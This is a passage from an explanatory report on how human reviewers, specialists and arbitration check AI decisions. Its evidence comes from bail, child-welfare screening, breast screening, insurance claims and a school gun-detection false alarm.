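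For some time after the launch, a fault made the database return zeros for some of the inputs, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. The county was open about this, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores shown with the correct ones in data covering 11,802 referrals. Doing this as an experiment would be unethical, because it would mean deliberately giving false scores to people who protect children.

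The workers noticed some of the mistakes. They sent 66% of all calls with a mandatory label for investigation, but 57% of those given the label by mistake. They were better at recognising scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. The investigations mostly supported their choices, as social workers then provided services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second.

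De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. The workers could open the same county records that the software was misreading, and they had heard the call. They had also done the job for years without a score. People who joined later might not have the same skill, which is worrying for any organisation that trains its reviewers with the AI system already running. Finally, the software displayed a score with no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

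This is good evidence that reviewers can detect errors in live work, but weaker evidence that their overrides made decisions more accurate on balance. Out of every 1,000 calls with a mandatory label, the workers declined to investigate 340. If 200 of the labels were wrong, the workers would have overridden 86 of those (43%) and 254 correct ones. At least about 40% of the labels would have to be wrong for most of the overrides to be correcting errors, and De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the errors in the scores as often mild.

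However, a "correct" label here is only a prediction made from the right inputs. A worker may have a good reason to decline a call with a correct label, for example if somebody investigated the family last month. So the study can't show how many of the 254 would have been mistakes.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Everyone in the federal probation data was living in the community, so the researchers could observe a new arrest whichever level the officer chose. This is a great advantage, because in many other settings the decision itself prevents researchers from observing whether it was right.

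Suppose an algorithm recommends which defendants a judge should release before trial, and one judge overrides it 100 times. In 50 cases she releases someone whom the algorithm would have detained. Of these people, 15 miss a court date or commit a new offence. The other 35 do neither, so those overrides look right. In the remaining 50 cases she detains someone whom the algorithm would have released. Nobody can know whether these people would have missed court or committed an offence, because they were in jail. Her override accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 35%, if none of them would have, to 85%, if all of them would have.

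This is the problem of selective labels, in which the outcome is known only for the option that someone chose. It affects most decisions in which organisations use reviewers. An employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have worked, and a county that sends no investigator to a home does not learn what the investigator would have found. An analyst who dropped the unknown cases and counted the rest would give this judge an accuracy of 70%, but that figure would describe only half of her overrides.

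### Ways round selective labels

One solution is to assign cases to reviewers at random and use the lenient reviewers' cases to learn about those that strict reviewers turn down. For example, three judges might receive the same mix of defendants and release 70%, 80% and 90% of them. Of the people they release, 14%, 16% and 18% commit misconduct. Extending the straight line through these figures to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 20% for the whole group, including the people all three judges would detain.

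*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used this method in a large city on the east coast of the United States, where a court rota assigns judges to defendants almost at random. The study covered 37,855 cases from 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The study defined "misconduct" as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

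A judge may override the algorithm because she would rather release more people, which is a disagreement about values. To exclude such disagreements, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the 80% with the lowest scores had been released instead.

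On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had picked the overrides at random. The 90% and 10% figures are the same in the journal version, published in 2025. Without the random assignment, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

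The method assumes that the line is a reasonable guide to the people whom no judge released, and that the judges are trying to prevent misconduct, which is the only purpose the law allows them here. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. The estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise for a court to identify its best judges and leave overrides to them. The claims office could easily assign claims to its ten reviewers at random, but it would have the same problem ranking them.

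Even when cases aren't assigned at random, researchers can compare reviewers who do similar work. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for a low-skilled service job and had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could ignore the rating. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, or a red one while a yellow or green one was. Their data covered 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after the test was introduced. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions open to them.

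The reasoning is indirect. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If they had made exceptions only when they knew something the test didn't measure, they should have ended up with better staff. Early departures matter in this job because half of all recruits leave within about three months and the first weeks are paid training. In the firms that also measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people.

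The evidence is weakened because the data don't record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter, so managers were going against advice that contained real information.

A company can also run an experiment, at least where a bad decision costs only money. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes one at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overrides significantly reduced profit overall. The merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining products but better on products whose sales were still growing, probably because a new product has little sales history for the tool to use, while a merchant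 may have heard from customers or suppliers that demand is about to rise.

For the claims office, a blind second review would be more practical than any of these. A second reviewer decides the same claim without seeing the AI system's output or the first reviewer's decision, since either might sway her. If the two reviewers disagree, a specialist can decide. The sample has to include cases where the first reviewer accepted the AI system's output as well as overrides, because the errors that reviewers missed are all among the accepted outputs.

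Those errors are hard to count. In the example at the start of the section, the reviewers approved 9,320 recommendations, and 200 of these, about one in 47, were wrong. A sample of 300 approvals would contain roughly six errors on average, but could easily contain two or twelve by chance. A sample of 1,000 would give a decent estimate, but at nine minutes per claim it would take 150 hours, a tenth of the office's reviewing time. The office could spread the work over several months.

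A blind review suits questions that can be settled from the file, such as whether a pipe burst. It is much less useful for predictions, such as whether a defendant will turn up in court, because a second judge who reads the same papers also has to guess, and both judges can agree and be wrong.

The last option is to wait for the outcome. A tumour that a radiologist dismissed as harmless will usually become apparent in time, whether or not the software flagged it. Waiting works well when the decision doesn't affect the outcome, but badly when it does, as with closer supervision or early treatment. Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful. The federal study needed two years of arrest records for each person, and the probation service changed its supervision levels in mid-2017, before many of those records were complete. With a delay that long, a provider that updates its model every few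 months would be learning about versions it no longer runs.

### When reviewers add accuracy

In most of these studies the average override made things worse, though every study included some people or situations for which this was not true. The systems were all fairly simple scoring tools that showed reviewers a number or a coloured label. A language model that gives fluent arguments for its recommendation could make reviewers better at finding its mistakes or more willing to accept them, and these studies are a poor guide to which would happen.

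Reviewers do best when they know something relevant that the system does not. The successful bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used. The less successful judges gave more weight to race and other demographic factors. They also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. Extra information is therefore not enough, because much of it is noise.

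Judges in this court could learn little about a defendant. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes and at which they rarely asked questions. A reviewer who can phone the plumber has a better chance of learning about the case. Angelova and colleagues also cite an experiment with radiologists in which AI predictions improved diagnoses on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

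Reviewers also have a good chance of being right when they can see an error in the system's inputs. The call workers in Allegheny County could find a history of earlier reports in the county's records when the software had read a zero. The reviewer who finds a plumber's invoice in the attachments can likewise correct the system without being better than it at prediction. A probation officer who thinks the form gives too little weight to drug use does need to predict better than the form, and the federal results suggest that she usually doesn't.

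Quick feedback should help too, though none of these studies varied how soon reviewers learned the outcome. A merchant can see within weeks whether a part is selling. A judge hears when people she released get into trouble, but never learns what the people she detained would have done. The feedback she gets can also mislead her. After a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less successful judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

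Public pressure doesn't seem to substitute for feedback. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain and went back to normal soon after, but misconduct hardly changed. An office that pushes its reviewers to override less may likewise get fewer overrides without getting better ones, and it would then also have to worry about reviewers accepting too much.

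The office would do better to work out override accuracy separately for each reason code. Suppose that in 160 of the 680 overrides, reviewers cite evidence that the system missed, and 90% of these overrides are right. The other 520 rest on a reviewer's feeling that a stain looks recent, and 30% of them are right. Together these give the 300 correct overrides in the original example. If reviewers made only the first kind, the office would finish the month with 372 errors instead of 580. It would have to check that they had really found evidence, though, because reviewers will soon learn to pick the code for missed evidence when they have only a strong feeling.

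## Sending disputed cases to a specialist

The claims office ended its month with 580 errors, including 200 that its reviewers missed and 380 that they introduced. If the office held all 680 overrides until a specialist decided who was right, and she was right 90% of the time, she would get 68 wrong. The 200 missed errors would never reach her, so the total would be 268.

At half an hour per dispute, the specialist's work would take 340 hours a month. A full-time reviewer works about 150 hours a month, so the office would need more than two full-time specialists. They would spend about 65 minutes for each of the 312 errors they avoid.

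A less accurate specialist could still be worth having. She would improve on the reviewers' decisions if she were right in more than 44% of disputes, but she would need to be right in more than 56% to improve on having no review. Disputes are probably harder than ordinary claims, so she may be less accurate on them than her general record suggests. If she is right in only 75% of disputes, the office ends up with 370 errors.

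### From dispute to decision

The office first has to decide which overrides to send to a specialist. In the earlier example, reviewers cited missed evidence in 160 overrides and were right in 90% of them. The specialist is no more accurate than that, so having her check these cases would not reduce errors on average. If the office accepts these overrides and sends her only the other 520, it still finishes with 268 errors and saves 80 hours. It could also set a minimum sum, since a dispute over €60 hardly justifies half an hour of a surveyor's time. Reviewers should also be able to refer a claim they cannot decide, even if they have not overridden the AI system.

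Who should receive a disputed case depends on the kind of disagreement, which the reason code should show. A building surveyor can judge a stain but cannot rule on the policy. For checking AI coding agents, Jarmak recommends sending each kind of error to the simplest mechanism that can detect it. By that rule, someone should phone the plumber about a doubtful invoice before involving a surveyor.

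The specialist should first read the file and record a provisional answer without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's reasons. The software can then show her both, because the reviewer may have found a decisive attachment that she missed. If she changes her mind, the office should keep both answers, which would help it find out whether seeing the opinions improves her decisions or merely sways her.

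If a homeowner has a hole in the ceiling, five working days might be a suitable deadline for the specialist. The office should hold back any refusal letter until the specialist decides. If the system recommends €2,900 and the reviewer wants to pay €4,200, the office can pay the undisputed €2,900 at once. If it is already paying rent on temporary accommodation, it should continue until the decision, because stopping a payment later is easier than finding a family another home.

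The office also needs a rule for disputes that miss the deadline. In this example the system is right in 56% of disputes, so letting its recommendation take effect would produce fewer errors than letting the override stand. But a homeowner whom a reviewer wanted to pay could then be refused because the queue was long. An office that considers wrongful refusals much worse than wrongful payments might reasonably let the override stand instead.

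The specialist's decision should then bind both the reviewer and the software, though the homeowner can still appeal. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, in which the software can proceed even after a rejection is recorded. The office can test whether the decision is binding by entering a dummy claim, having the specialist reject the refusal, and checking that no refusal letter goes out. The specialist's decision goes in the outcome field of the override record, where it can later serve as training data.

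### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening provides the best measurements of this procedure. In many European programmes, two trained readers examine each mammogram (breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, other readers or a larger group decide. This step is called arbitration in Britain and a consensus conference in Germany. Some British centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others arbitrate every case in which at least one reader wanted a recall. Researchers can later check many of the decisions against biopsies and cancer diagnoses.

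Three recent studies gave AI different roles in this process. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination, and it marked suspicious areas. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of about 462,000 women. Two radiologists read every examination and could choose to use software that tagged some as normal and warned them about others. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in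 which Google's AI system replaced the second reader for past examinations of 45,602 women at two London centres, and readers arbitrated the resulting cases afresh.

| Study | Cancers detected per 1,000 women (without AI → with AI) | Women recalled (without AI → with AI) | Effect on workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernström and colleagues | 5.0 → 6.4 | 1.9% → 2.1% | 44% fewer readings |
| Eisemann and colleagues | 5.7 → 6.7 | 3.8% → 3.7% | Two readers throughout; consensus conferences 111 → 113 per 1,000 women |
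| Warren and colleagues | 7.6 → 7.8 | 4.2% → 3.9% | 46% fewer screening readings, 53% more arbitrations |

The rows are not comparable. Warren and colleagues, for instance, also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed up to 39 months after the mammogram. The differences in detection and recall in their study were small and could have been due to chance.

The Swedish software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and only the top tenth went to two radiologists. Radiologists could see the score but were told to read the images before turning on the AI's marks. They could clear a woman against the software's advice or refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. For the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, recall was the default, and radiologists could decide against it only if the finding was an obvious false alarm.

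*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on cancers that appeared in the same women between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the AI procedure was not more than 20% worse. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), with no increase in false alarms. The trial compared two complete procedures, so it can't separate the effect of the consensus meetings from that of the software.

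In PRAIM, if a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed a warning that pointed to the area. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156. Nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer, because doctors did not investigate the findings, which is another example of the selective labels problem. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow these women for two to three years.

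Disagreements in the other direction led to far fewer cancer detections. Radiologists sent 8,032 examinations that the software had tagged as normal to a consensus conference and found 20 cancers, about one for every 400 conferences. Each conference takes at least three radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, there would have been 19% fewer conferences, and the detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than without AI instead of 17.6% higher. That loss is statistically small but serious for the women whose cancers would have been missed. It may also be an underestimate, because radiologists could see the tag and may have dismissed some cancers because of it.

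PRAIM was not randomised. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations tagged normal and switched to their old software for the rest. The researchers had to correct for this statistically, so the Swedish trial is better evidence that AI increases detection.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that pools earlier studies, reports that recalls fell by about 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. It attributes such differences to the threshold each programme chose and how it settled disagreements, rather than to the algorithm.

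### Cancers that arbitrators dismissed

In British breast cancer screening, the main drawback of replacing one of the two human readers with AI is extra arbitration. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated the change using past examinations of about 116,000 women from five screening services. Screening readings fell by 46% and arbitration readings rose by 60%. Total reading time still fell by 32%, and one human reader with the AI picked out 17.7% more cancers than two human readers.

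But that last figure describes detection before arbitration. Warren and colleagues used data from two of the same services to show what happened afterwards. Twenty-two experienced readers worked in pairs, as they would in a clinic. They first examined the current and earlier mammograms, then saw the human reader's opinion and the areas the AI had marked, and agreed on a decision.

The pairs overruled the AI's advice to recall 2,400 women, of whom 2,307 did not have cancer and 93 did, so 96% of these overrides were correct. That is not much higher than the 93% a pair would have got right by clearing every woman whose case went to arbitration, since 93% of them had no cancer.

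The original screening had also missed 80 of the 93 cancers, which were found later. The AI was unusually good at finding such cancers. Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI together flagged 32% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, these figures fell to 9% and 6%. Arbitration eliminated most false alarms, but it also discarded most of the early detections that were the best reason for using the AI.

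Some of the arbitrators' doubts were sensible. Researchers could check the location of the tumour for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of these cases the AI had marked only the wrong place. But in 24 cases it had marked only the tumour, and the arbitrators still dismissed its advice. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all AI cases at arbitration. The AI did not analyse earlier images, so arbitrators may have discounted its advice when they saw no change. They also did not see how confident the AI was.

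This is a hard problem for any organisation that gives a specialist the final word. If the system can detect something that the specialist cannot, she will tend to reject those findings along with its mistakes. For example, a claims system might recognise forged invoices from a pattern that no surveyor would notice. Warren and colleagues suggest displaying the AI's confidence and telling readers how its past predictions turned out. They also raise the possibility of recalling women without arbitration when the AI is very confident. The Swedish rule for the top 1% is a cautious version of that approach. The claims office could investigate a sample of the warnings that its specialist dismissed, which would at least show whether any of them were correct.

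### Training a model to pass cases on

The procedures described so far send a case to a specialist after a disagreement or under a fixed rule. In learning to defer, developers instead train a model to choose between answering a case itself and passing it to an expert. The model should pass on the cases where the expert is more likely than the model to be right. These may differ from the cases where the model is least certain. For example, a photograph may be too blurred for either of them to judge.

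The training needs a loss function, a formula that assigns a penalty to each outcome. For a single case it can be written as:

Loss = (1 − *r*) × [*h* ≠ *y*] + *r* × ([*m* ≠ *y*] + *β*)

Here *y* is the correct answer, *h* is the model's answer and *m* is the expert's. The value of *r* is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it answers. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The fee *β* accounts for the expert's time, measured on the same scale as errors. A fee of 0.1 means the office would accept one extra error to avoid ten consultations. The model should therefore pass a case on when the expert's chance of being wrong, plus the fee, is lower than the model's.

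When there are several experts, each with their own fee, the rule in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) is to choose whoever has the lowest expected total cost. Suppose the claims model has a 30% chance of misjudging a stain. A surveyor has a 5% chance and a fee of 0.10, for a total of 0.15, while a policy lawyer has a 35% chance and a fee of 0.05, for a total of 0.40. The surveyor's total is the lowest, so the claim should go to the surveyor. If the dispute were about the word "gradual", the lawyer would probably be better. If the claim were simple and the model had only a 3% chance of error, the model should answer, because either fee alone exceeds 0.03.

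This loss is hard to train on directly. Models learn through many tiny adjustments, and most of these leave the loss unchanged until an answer suddenly flips. Researchers therefore use a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat passing the case on as one more possible answer. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and *p*(pass) the probability it gives to passing the case on, their surrogate, without a fee, is:

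−log *p*(*y*) − [*m* = *y*] × log *p*(pass)

The second term applies only when the expert was right, so training encourages the model to send the expert the kinds of case that the expert handles well. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it also minimises the true loss if the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern.

Later work found a gap in this guarantee for real models, which are more limited. Even when some model of the chosen type could avoid all errors by deferring at the right times, training on the earlier surrogate losses might not find it. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposed a surrogate loss that avoids this problem, but left open whether it kept the original guarantee. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) developed losses with both properties.

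Other papers extend the method to teams. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) derives a family of surrogate losses for several experts, who can be people or other models. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers both training the model and its deferral rule together and training only the rule for an existing model. The second option would suit the claims office, which cannot retrain its provider's model.

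Dvijotham and colleagues describe CoDoC, a system from Google researchers and their partners that also keeps the existing model, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). CoDoC learns from past cases at which confidence scores a diagnostic model is more reliable than clinicians, and sends cases with other scores to clinicians. On past British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading and arbitration, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In live use, however, clinicians would know that the software had sent them the difficult cases, and might read them differently.

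An organisation that wants to use learning to defer needs the expert's answers to many past cases, including easy ones, together with the correct answers. If the surveyor retires, her past answers may be a poor guide to her successor's. The basic loss also leaves out capacity. It is calculated for each claim separately, so a system trained with it could send 900 claims to someone who has time for 600. The office could raise the fee until the specialist had time for every claim sent, but it would have to adjust the fee whenever staffing changed.

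### New Zealand's accident insurer

The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), New Zealand's public accident insurer, uses a large language model to flag injured people's claims that may no longer qualify for weekly payments. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) describes the process, based on internal documents. The model reads medical notes, scans, letters and transcripts of phone calls. A case manager looks at each flagged claim and can refer it to a clinical advisor. During the trial, which began in October 2025, staff had to give these claims high priority and review them within 72 hours.

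The trial covered only bruises, sprains and strains, and excluded complex and sensitive claims. ACC's first version of the tool flagged about 80% of claims for possible suspension of payments, and human checks found that most of the flags were false positives. ACC changed the instructions and settled on a third version, which flagged about half of claims.

When staff selected claims for review without the tool, clinical advisors recommended suspending payments in about 15% of them. With the tool, the figure rose to 23.5%. If that percentage refers to all the claims the tool flagged, about three-quarters of its flags did not lead to a recommendation to suspend. This is only a rough guide to disagreement, since a review can also end with extra rehabilitation or financial support. The figure may have risen because the tool found better candidates or because its flags influenced the people who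 checked them.

The disagreement rate in live use is unknown. ACC told Bradley that the tool had flagged just over 2,100 claims since June 2026 but did not break down the outcomes. ACC also maintains that the tool makes no recommendations, although in the trial it sorted claims into "suspend", "client on track" and "cannot assess".

Some features of the procedure make independent judgement harder. By the time a claim reaches the clinical advisor, the software has flagged it as a candidate for suspension and the case manager has treated it as one. The trial instructions told staff to ask "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", which presupposes the answer. A second prepared question, whether the clinical information supported a link between the symptoms and the covered injury, was more neutral. ACC could measure the flag's influence by giving advisors a mix of flagged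 and unflagged claims without telling them which were which.

In the trial, the human check also covered only claims that the tool marked "suspend", though a claimant wrongly marked "on track" might be missing a treatment or a diagnosis. According to News Wire's *ACC is using an AI tool to find injured New Zealanders* (2026), an AI-written summary of Bradley's report, Warren Forster, a lawyer who represents claimants, objected that ACC was selecting people to leave the scheme when it could have used the technology to find missed diagnoses. He also reported that most clients he had represented after recent suspensions overturned the decision with medical evidence, sometimes after months. Their success rate cannot serve as the tool's error rate, because they are people who sought a lawyer and it is not known how many of them the tool had flagged.

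### Queues, shortages and split opinions

A specialist who sees the first two opinions too early may choose between them even when both are wrong. In the Swedish trial, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes this as standard practice in the region. The London arbitrators looked at the images first, but they knew which opinion came from the AI. Researchers therefore can't tell to what extent the arbitrators rejected the AI's advice because of the images or because it came from a machine.

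Queues build up faster than managers might expect. If the claims office hires two specialists, they can settle 600 disputes a month, or 30 per working day. If 680 arrive each month, the backlog grows by 80 a month. After two months, 160 claims are waiting, which is more than five days' work, and the office can no longer meet its deadline. Sending the specialists only the 520 less reliable overrides would prevent the backlog.

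A badly chosen threshold can fill the queue much sooner. Kelly and colleagues ran their AI system at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect patients' care. The thresholds came from 2016 data, and in the first weeks the system flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, compared with 4% to 5% for the first human readers. The team adjusted the thresholds after about two weeks, which brought the rates down to 6.7% at one screening service and 10% at the other. In live use, many of the excess recalls would have gone to arbitration.

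Even a well-chosen threshold can shift work to the people in shortest supply. At the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements, replacing a reader with AI raised arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. Warren and colleagues estimate that the change still cut total reading time by 36%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. But some British services employ radiographers who read mammograms and do not arbitrate, so AI may save radiographers' time while giving radiologists more work. Britain already has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and the shortfall is forecast to reach 40% in 2028.

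When no specialist is available, an organisation can wait if waiting is safe, or pay for an outside opinion. A second reviewer who decides without seeing the earlier opinions is a cheaper substitute, but may miss the same things as the first. If the decision can't wait, the organisation should choose the option that is easiest to undo and record it as provisional, so that later readers of the log don't assume a specialist approved it.

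Specialists also disagree with each other. If two of them each decide correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 18% of claims. A third could settle those. For the 680 disputes, this would reduce the specialists' errors from 68 to 19, but it would increase the time they spend from 340 hours to 741. Avoiding each additional error would take about eight hours, compared with 65 minutes when one specialist decides alone. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a missing document can mislead all three. The office might reserve this process for very large claims and have two specialists decide a small sample of claims to check how consistent its specialists are.

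If the specialists agree on the facts but differ over what the policy means, the office should get a ruling on the policy instead of a third opinion. It should hold similar claims until it has that ruling.

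## Marking outputs as unreliable and passing the correction on

In one version of the ceiling claim, the reviewer approved the refusal on Monday and found the plumber's invoice on Thursday. By then the homeowner may have forwarded the refusal letter to his bank, a colleague may have relied on the entry "gradual" to refuse the downstairs neighbour's claim for the flooded kitchen, and the provider may have collected the case as training data. Correcting the claim file would not fix any of these.

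### What a flag covers and how long it lasts

An unreliability flag can cover one output, a class of outputs or everything a model version produces. In the claims office, the arrangements might look like this:

| | One output | A class of outputs | A model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The refusal of the ceiling claim | Refusals where the file contains photographed documents | Version 4.2 |
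| Who sets it | Any reviewer | The person who analyses the overrides, or the provider | The manager responsible for the system, or the provider |
| Who sees it | Everyone who received the output or opens it later | Reviewers, before they read the recommendation | All users, including the provider's other customers |
| What it blocks | Letters and decisions that rely on the output | Approval without a check of the original documents | Any use of the version's outputs without a full check |
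| When it lapses | When a specialist confirms the output; otherwise never | When a sample of new outputs shows that the fault has gone | When a corrected version replaces it, though old outputs keep the flag |

A reviewer should be able to flag a single output immediately, because a mistaken flag usually only causes a delay. Flagging a class affects many more claims, so the office might leave that to one person. That person has to define the class by something the software can detect in advance, such as the language of the claim form, the patient's age group or a range of confidence scores. "Claims with misleading photographs" won't work, because nobody knows which photographs are misleading until someone has checked them.

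Class flags also need a review date, since otherwise they tend to stay in place for years after the fault is gone. Automatic expiry would be worse, because the fault may still be there when the flag expires. A flag on a whole version still lets people use its outputs with care. If they can't do so safely, the office needs to suspend the version.

Some American schools use Gaggle, software that monitors pupils' school accounts for signs of danger. Fortune (2025) published an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle reported to the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and over 200 of these, roughly a quarter, were false alarms from homework. The district could mark homework alerts as unreliable and have a teacher read the assignment before anyone questions the pupil. Discarding these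 alerts would be dangerous, because a pupil may write about suicide in an essay and mean it. Companies rarely disclose their false alarm rates, so a school that doesn't record its own false alarms will probably never learn which kinds of alert are unreliable.

### The cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a packet of Doritos. The county's schools use an AI system made by Omnilert to search images from thousands of security cameras for guns, and the system flagged Allen.

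Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the intended procedure. Trained staff in the central safety department look at each alert and either validate or cancel it, and they notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes". The school system's timeline for that evening shows how far events departed from this:

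| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7.23 pm | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

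Several officers pointed guns at Allen, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him. He told The Baltimore Banner that they found only the crisp packet.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated after complaints about the system. According to The Baltimore Banner, which quotes the investigation report at length, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed that message only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and heard from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

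Allen and three other students sued in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, their complaint alleges that the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaint also alleges that officers searched all four teenagers, but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that they detained four and searched one.

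Three people checked the image and correctly overrode the AI system within about two minutes, but their correction went out separately from the false alert. The principal could open the video and study it without seeing that the alert was no longer valid. A safer link would have opened a page with "Cancelled at 7.06 pm" across the image. The Inspector General recommended that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. This would help if the app prominently displays each alert's current status.

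The cancellation also blocked only one route to the police. A principal worried about a gun could still call the resource officer, who could call the precinct. Any screenshot they shared would not have linked back to the alert's status. By the time officers set out, the message had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Nothing in the timeline indicates that anyone told them an AI system had raised the alarm or that safety staff had dismissed it. WMAR-2 News reports that the Inspector General warned that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved. Police dispatchers could ask whether a report of a gun comes from the camera system and, if so, check the alert's status with the safety department while officers are on their way.

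Some people in the police already had the information. Ten of the 15 people who received the Kenwood notification worked for the county police, and a police facilitator had helped cancel it. But the information did not reach the armed officers. Sending a correction to everyone who received the original doesn't help people who heard about it second-hand.

If fewer people had received the alert, fewer could have passed the error on. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told the *Banner* that "principals are not security experts" and that his district had had no false positives. He also described contacting parents about toy weapons, so he presumably doesn't count alerts that his own team resolves as false positives. But if the team misses an alert, nobody at the school will have seen it.

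Even the rule for principals was unclear. A spokeswoman first said that the Kenwood principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then said that administrators should deal directly with the central safety staff. Investigators heard that principals had received training before the AI system went live, but the school system supplied no attendance logs to prove it.

Another problem was that alerts could seem more reliable than they were, even before anyone cancelled them. Staff had received thousands since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. According to the complaint, this one carried a confidence rating of 90%. Omnilert's monitoring team had also verified the image before forwarding it. A principal could reasonably conclude from the rating and the verification that there probably was a gun, although past alerts suggested otherwise. Every alert could instead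 arrive marked "unconfirmed: do not act unless the safety department validates it".

A narrower class flag would be harder to define, because Omnilert and the Inspector General explain the error differently. An Omnilert spokesman blamed the lighting, the colour of the packet and the way Allen held it. The Inspector General attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of his hand near the hip or pocket, not to the packet. Omnilert could look for other false alarms caused by shiny packaging if its explanation is right, but if the Inspector General is right, the error could recur with almost anything a pupil holds at his side.

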